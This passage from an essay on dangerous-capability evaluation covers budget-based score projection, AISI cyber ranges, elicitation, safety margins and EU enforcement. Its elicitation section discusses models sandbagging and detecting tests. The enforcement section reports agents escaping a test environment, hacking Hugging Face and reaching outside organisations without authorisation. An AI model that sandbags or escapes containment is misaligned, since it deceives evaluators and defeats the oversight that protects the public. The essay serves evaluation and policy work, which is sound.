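Going from $100 to $10 million multiplies the budget by 100,000, which is five tenfold steps. The simplest projection is a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

projected score = tested score + slope × log₁₀(threat actor's budget ÷ tested budget)

If a model scores 30% at $100 and gains 10 points each time the budget grows tenfold, it would reach 80% at $10 million. Brown argues for this kind of projection on the grounds that performance in AISI's long tests rises gradually up to 100 million tokens.

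Extending the same line, which adds 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, would take a model from 60% at $100 to an impossible 110% at $10 million. Evaluators can avoid this by projecting the odds of success instead of the success rate. If the last tenfold increase raised the score from 50% to 60%, the odds rose from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of the five remaining tenfold increases gives about 11.4, or a success rate of about 92%.

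A curve may also flatten much earlier, as the curves on HealthBench did within 16,000 tokens. An evaluator who applied a slope from hacking challenges to medical questions would badly overestimate the gain from using more tokens. A slope for one long attempt also doesn't apply to thousands of parallel attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one to three tenfold increases over the usual budgets, so a projection across five goes well beyond their data.

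Errors in the other direction happen when a task requires a minimum number of tokens. If a model never succeeds at any budget up to 10 million tokens, the measured slope is zero, even if the model would succeed at 30 million.

Because of all this, an evaluator should publish several projections with the assumption behind each. Here the tested score is again 30% at $100, and the measured slope is 10 points but could be as high as 14:

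| Assumption about higher budgets | Criminal group, $100,000 | State, $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No further gain | 30% | 30% |
| 10 points for the next step, then half as much each time | 48% | 49% |
| 10 points for every step | 60% | 80% |
| 14 points for every step | 72% | 100% |

If the evaluator has set 75% as the dangerous level, the model stays below it in every row for the criminal group. For the state, the range runs from a harmless level to certain success, so the test can't rule out the capability.

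The evaluator could narrow the range by continuing 20 of the failed attempts from $100 to $1,000, which would cost at most $18,000. If the true gain is 10 points, about one in seven of the failed attempts should succeed when continued, and the chance that none of the 20 succeeds is about 5%. AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from cheaper runs as an open question and is developing methods for it.

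### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, for example, is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks safely. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's newer range used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 30 million tokens would cost about $69, so a $100 budget would barely have covered the cheapest successes.

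Counting completed steps gives more information at small budgets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the steps aren't equally hard, so completing 16 doesn't mean a model is halfway to success. A model can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed a second range, on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

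AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, 6 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, and 3 of 10 with one from 7% to 65%. The two Mythos Preview results alone don't establish that the later version was better, although it also finished the second range, which no model had done before. The earlier version, unlike the later one, was still improving at 100 million tokens.

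In the range, the attacker already has access to a small network with weak security and no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The score underestimates what a patient attacker could do because the model's tokens are limited. It also overestimates what an attacker could do against a well-run company, which would have active defenders.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately weak path. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest of which cost about $50.

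The median run cost $168, so at least half the runs cost that much or more. A cap of $100 per run would therefore have lowered the score from 100% to 50% or less.

AISI had switched off the developer's safeguards, so these results describe an attacker who doesn't face them, not what a novice could do with the public product. Zorz lists other limits: the network was small, no person or AI responded to incidents, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. For a state, which has such attackers, that measurement matters more than the agent's score working alone.

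### What a low score proves

Redwood Research describes elicitation as replacing the people or model an evaluator can't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. The evaluator then treats the stand-in's result as an upper bound on what the untrusted people or model could do.

Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. A red team stands in for the adversary, and the bound holds if the team is more capable. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely number of lone terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. An evaluator can use figures to compare labour and skill. If five engineers fail to elicit a capability after four weeks, or 800 hours of work in total, that is good evidence that a novice would fail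 too, but weak evidence about a criminal group with ten engineers and three months, or about 4,800 hours.

Matching the test to a threat actor's resources partly answers the objection that evaluations can never establish upper bounds. Evaluations can't show the most that anyone could ever do with a model, but they can support a limit on what a named adversary could do with today's methods. No red team can stand in for the whole research community, which may publish a much better scaffold next year. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers.

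Generalisation-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on the dangerous behaviour that deployment might bring out in a model without anyone trying to extract it. A skilled red team isn't enough for this, because the model may be underperforming on purpose, may have learned an aversion to harmful tasks, or may be imitating how a person would answer when it could do better.

An evaluator can argue that sandbagging is unlikely by showing that the model can't work out such a strategy, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, and that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks risks producing an odd pattern of scores, and one that sandbags on many is more likely to have the habit trained out of it. This argument is reasonable for programming, where evaluators know what to expect, but much weaker for unfamiliar abilities, such as deceiving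 a monitoring system. Redwood Research thought that models at the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging, but models have since improved too much for evaluators to rely on that.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, so that underperforming lowers its reward. This fails if the model performs well in training and sandbags only in the test. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, puts five in the training set at random and tests on the rest. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include that task. Putting different versions of every task in both sets would ensure that it does. The training might then teach the model something new, but that is acceptable when the aim is an upper bound on its capability.

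A model may also detect that it didn't write the demonstrations, and could then imitate them in training but still underperform when it writes its own answers. One remedy Redwood Research describes is to insert human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that it can't predict which kind comes next.

| Test with a low score | What the score supports |
|---|---|
| A red team with more skill, time and money than the threat actor, and no sandbagging | The threat actor probably can't get a dangerous result with today's methods |
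| A red team with fewer resources than the threat actor | The task isn't easy, but the threat actor might still manage it |
| Prompting only, when the model might be sandbagging | Very little about what could appear in deployment |
| Fine-tuning on similar tasks, with good demonstrations or reliable rewards | The model probably lacks the ability |

A low score can still be useful when a model sandbags. If the model underperforms for everyone who only prompts it, a novice will get the same poor results as the evaluator. But if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, a low score from prompting doesn't reliably predict even a novice's results.

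### Safety margins and falling prices

A safety margin is the gap between the score at which an evaluator acts and the score at which the model would be dangerous. It allows for whatever the test left out. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may leave some underperformance, as long as a safety margin covers it.

An evaluator can use the slope of the score curve to set the margin. Suppose the dangerous level is 75%, the evaluator tests at $1,000, and the criminal group has $100,000. If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, the margin should be 20 points. If a second team has shown that a better scaffold adds another 10 points, the evaluator should act at 45%. Choosing the margin before the test prevents anyone from shrinking it once the score is known. With a wide margin, however, some harmless models will get heavy safeguards.

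A margin that is wide enough today may not last, because inference keeps getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running models on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall by between 9 and 900 times a year, with a median of 50. All these figures are rough. When he took a weighted average and left out one group of results with an outlier, the factor was 27. A result that costs $1 million today would then cost:

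| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | $111,000 | $12,300 |
| 27 times | $37,000 | $1,370 |
| 73 times | $13,700 | $188 |

Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the rates in the table, that 10,000-fold drop would take about two to four years. Even at these rates, a result that only a state can afford when a developer releases a model may be within a criminal group's budget a year later and close to a novice's the year after.

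Much of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work for less, so the tested model may not become this much cheaper to run. The median cost of solving Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor. A threat actor who can switch models still gets the saving. If access to the newer model is restricted, the actor has to wait for the old one to get cheaper or for an open model to catch up.

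A 73-fold fall in prices over a year has almost the same effect as two tenfold increases in budget. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold step, the same budget would yield about 19 more points after a year. A margin of one tenfold step would last about six months at that rate, or a year if prices fell only 9-fold. Evaluators should therefore set an expiry date for a low score and retest before it.

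### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, gives two examples. The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports for models above 10²⁶. Regulators can check training compute before anyone runs a capability test, but it doesn't include the compute users later put into inference.

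In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord argues that if developers can improve performance by using more compute for inference, a model below a training-compute threshold may become as capable as one above it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that thresholds may become less useful as triggers for scrutiny and safeguards. Caparelli Piochi points to DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 even though its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

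The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, has proposed much stricter limits in an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight above 10²². Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in a MIRI programme, tested whether more inference could make up for such limits on training. At his exchange rate of about 25 times as much inference for a tenth of the training, a 10²⁴ model would need about 16,000 times as many tokens to match a 10²⁷ one. A $1 task would cost $16,000, which a criminal group could afford. But in his data, performance levels off long before inference increases that much, so he concludes that the thresholds remain viable if regulators allow for some gain from inference.

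Ord also worries about inference during training. A developer could have a model reason at length, train a new model of similar size on the best results, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that developers are doing this, but the conditions for it exist, since models are getting smaller relative to the amount of training they receive and inference is getting cheaper. MIRI partly anticipates the problem by proposing a separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training. A regulator who counts only the final training run could still miss the compute used to produce its data.

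In a poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to a model, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. This would be better than testing at a default setting. But Caparelli Piochi also notes that an agent may call a model hundreds of times on one task, so a limit per call doesn't limit the total. Open models have no provider to enforce even that limit. Regulators can still use a training threshold to decide which models to examine first, but the budget for the examination has to be based on the threat actor's resources.

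## Checking an evaluation against the standards

Through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the EU already asks developers of the most advanced models to match their tests to the resources of likely misusers. Independent experts drafted the code as a guide to complying with the AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The rules on testing for dangerous capabilities are in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

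### What the EU Code asks

The chapter defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" in order to accurately measure everything the model could probably achieve. The definition also covers propensities (a model's tendencies) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do).

Under Appendix 3, developers must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. These have to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix gives examples of how to do this: adapting test-time compute (another name for inference compute), rate limits, scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning the model, and engineering the prompts. Developers must meet at least two conditions:

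- Their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can build its own scaffold, a test with a bare prompt isn't enough.
- The test must match the expected use. If the developer plans to put the model into a coding product, or similar models already run in one, the test needs an equivalent scaffold and tools.

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't justify a small token budget by pointing out that its competitors use the same one.

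The Code gives few numbers, however:

| Resource | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | The number of tokens |
| Scaffold | At least as good as a likely misuser's, and equivalent to expected products | The hours of engineering |
| Fine-tuning | One of the suggested techniques | Whether a particular test needs it, and how much data |
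| Evaluators' time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Which tests need longer |
| Safety margin | An allowance for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail | The size of the margin |

The chapter's most specific description of a threat actor is in its rules on protecting model weights from theft. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The rules on elicitation don't mention this group, but an evaluator who needs a starting point could use this description. A developer that expects such a group to try to steal its model should also find out what the group could do with the model.

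Developers report their results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. They must explain in the report how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities, what resources the evaluators had, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across settings. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which would let the office spot a crashing tool or a string of refusals. Developers must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

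Developers must update these reports if an increase in inference compute materially changes what a model can do, and usually every six months for their most capable models. The public may see much less than the AI Office, because developers only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

One exemption lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that went through the full process. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, but two models with equal scores at a small budget can score very differently at a large one. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, a condition that is easier to meet if it has never run the two models at a large budget.

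### Enforcement in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act either way. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers aren't on the list.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. As Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, says in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have an extra year.

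The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its requests dealt with "external evaluation", security and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the requests to two incidents that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face; in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in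 such cases.

Documents can show which token budget a developer used. To find out whether it was large enough, the office would often have to rerun the test with a larger one. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

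### Developers' frameworks and US state laws

The Code lets developers define their own capability levels and describe their methods in their own safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks have set a high standard for elicitation. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would try to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model. It planned to use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Anthropic's policy, before the company rewrote it in February 2026, provided for tests on models without safety training. The company also promised to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker.

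Neither document set a token budget, an omission Brown criticized in most such frameworks. A promise to use the best scaffold is hard to check if readers don't know when the evaluators stopped the agent. Readers also need to know which score would count as dangerous, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss didn't specify that score.

Early safety margins were meant to help if a developer trained a much larger model between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, expressed its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase, with a sixfold safety buffer. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase. Both companies also planned to retest every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning. Buffers like these give no direct protection if somebody runs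 the same model with 20 times as many tokens.

US state law covers elicitation in less detail. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they use outside evaluators, but it sets no standard for elicitation. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to consider whether running a model with more compute, modifying it or combining it with other software would increase the danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

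### Access levels for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can fine-tune a model or switch off its safeguards only if the developer lets them. The Code requires "adequate" access, without specifying exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make it concrete with three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

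| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Querying the model, a helpful-only version and versions from earlier in training; reading the reasoning; switching safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; changing the sampling method; log-probabilities | Full access to internal signals; fine-tuning with a custom objective |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Inference settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts |
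| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Log-probabilities show how much probability a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model that answers multiple-choice questions directly would pick a particular answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can see the 2% immediately. Deeper access can therefore partly compensate for a short test.

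Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to the "state of the art" and AL3 to more innovative methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code. I think this is too low for many tests, because AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning. If the likely misuser could fine-tune the model, an evaluator with AL1 can't do everything that person could unless the developer runs the training for the evaluator.

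Even AL1 allows far more time than evaluators have often had. AISI and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, which often reveal only the obvious problems. These evaluators usually don't have time to build a scaffold, adapt a test or repeat a failed run.

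Twenty business days is enough time for all of this, though the largest tasks can still take up most of it. The 19-day *MirrorCode* run would just fit into four weeks, with no time for a second run. If evaluators start early, the developer may still be changing the model, so customers may get a different version from the one tested.

Some of the work can continue after release. Under the Code, developers must generally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This access helps with slow tests, but it comes too late to inform the release decision.

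### The developers' case for limiting access

Developers worry most about security. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size, and full access to its internal signals might let somebody reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model or probes its safety filters learns how to get past them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. Evaluators who work with several developers might also accidentally carry technical knowledge from one company to another.

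Outside tests also take staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up secure access, negotiate terms and oversee the work, and the people who know how to do this may be busy with the release. A longer test may delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can reduce both problems with methods that other industries already use. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an interface. Accounts can expire automatically, evaluators can read sensitive documents on site, and one staff member can coordinate everything. They conclude that AL2 is feasible for leading developers. Their case would be stronger if they also estimated the staff time these safeguards take.

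The security objection is strongest against AL3, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026. It is much weaker against longer tests, because someone who can only send prompts to a model learns little more about its internal design in four weeks than in one. For most evaluations, extending the test from one week to four should therefore be easier to justify than moving from AL2 to AL3.

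### What published studies leave out

Developers and regulators may also rely on published studies, for example to argue that language models can't yet do a certain job. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined which models such studies tested and how well the studies described the settings. It covered 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine, law, education, programming or scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details from the abstracts and, for the roughly one quarter of papers where it was available, the full text.

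In the median paper, the strongest model tested scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index than the best model available at the time. This gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

These figures depend on some guesswork. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. When they assumed 365 days instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.52. They also counted "ChatGPT" without a version number as GPT-3.5. The gap remained positive and kept growing whichever delay they assumed, so published tests lag behind the best models, but perhaps by much less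 than 10 points.

Papers also often omitted the settings they used. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Among those that tested models that could use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the models had any. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts reported every setting that applied. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

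Small losses from poor settings can compound. If each of nine settings cuts a model's remaining performance by 10%, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its original performance. In Gringras and Salahshoor's example for SWE-Bench Verified, nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model. The audit also doesn't show that any particular study reached the wrong conclusion, since the researchers didn't rerun the tests with stronger models.

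They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its core consists of three facts:

- The exact version of the model.
- What the result is supposed to be about, such as cheap models or the best AI available. The tested model has to fit that description.
- Whether the model used its reasoning mode, if it has one.

A paper can usually state the three core facts in two sentences: "We tested the May 2026 version of model X with reasoning off. Our conclusions apply to low-cost models used in this way." The checklist also covers details such as the test date, tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the core facts are not enough, because they omit the token budget, the amount of fine-tuning and the hours the evaluators worked. Publishing a curve of score against token budget, along with the amount of fine-tuning and the evaluators' hours,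 would supply most of the missing information.

### A worked judgement

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "scored 30% and is below the threshold" on a test of hacking. Before accepting this, a reviewer needs to know at least the following:

| Fact | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Threshold and safety margin | Extra safeguards apply from 50%; the model would be dangerous at 65% |
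| Threat actor | A criminal group with $100,000 and three months |
| Size of the test | 100 tasks, with one attempt at each |
| Overlap with training | None found; the tasks are new and private |
| Fine-tuning | None, because customers can't fine-tune the model |
| Scaffold | A public one that two engineers adapted over three weeks |
| Submissions and feedback | Repeated submissions with feedback, as an attacker would have on a private copy of the target |
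| Expiry date | Six months after the test |
| Token budget and shape of the curve | Not stated |
| Model version and refusals | Not stated |

A score of 30% on 100 tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40% for the true success rate. Even the top of that range is well below 50%, so the claim looks safe on the facts provided.

The reviewer then asks for the missing facts and learns that the developer stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, when the score was still rising by 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The criminal group could afford 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times as many. If the trend continued, the score at that budget would be 30 + 12 × log₁₀ 20, or about 46%.

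The developer had also tested the public version of the model, which refused 20 of the 100 tasks, and counted the refusals as failures. The model solved 30 of the 80 tasks it attempted, or 37.5%. If the group could bypass the refusals, and the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, 37.5% is the better estimate at 2.5 million tokens.

Either correction alone leaves the model below the 50% threshold, but the two together put it above. The refused tasks contributed nothing to the slope, so a gain of 12 points across all 100 tasks is a gain of 15 points across the 80 the model attempted. The estimate becomes 37.5 + 15 × log₁₀ 20, or about 57%, which leaves only 8 points of the safety margin to cover better scaffolds and cheaper tokens.

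The curve might flatten before 50 million tokens, so the reviewer can't conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but the developer can't rule it out. To find out, the developer could continue the 50 failed attempts up to 50 million tokens and give the 20 refused tasks to a helpful-only version with the same cap. No attempt in AISI's hacking tests with that cap cost more than $60, so at similar prices the 70 attempts would cost at most $4,200. If the estimate is right, about 16 of the 50 continued attempts and 11 of the 20 new ones should succeed. Until it runs these attempts, the developer can only say that the public version scored 30% at 2.5 million tokens, with refusals counted as failures.
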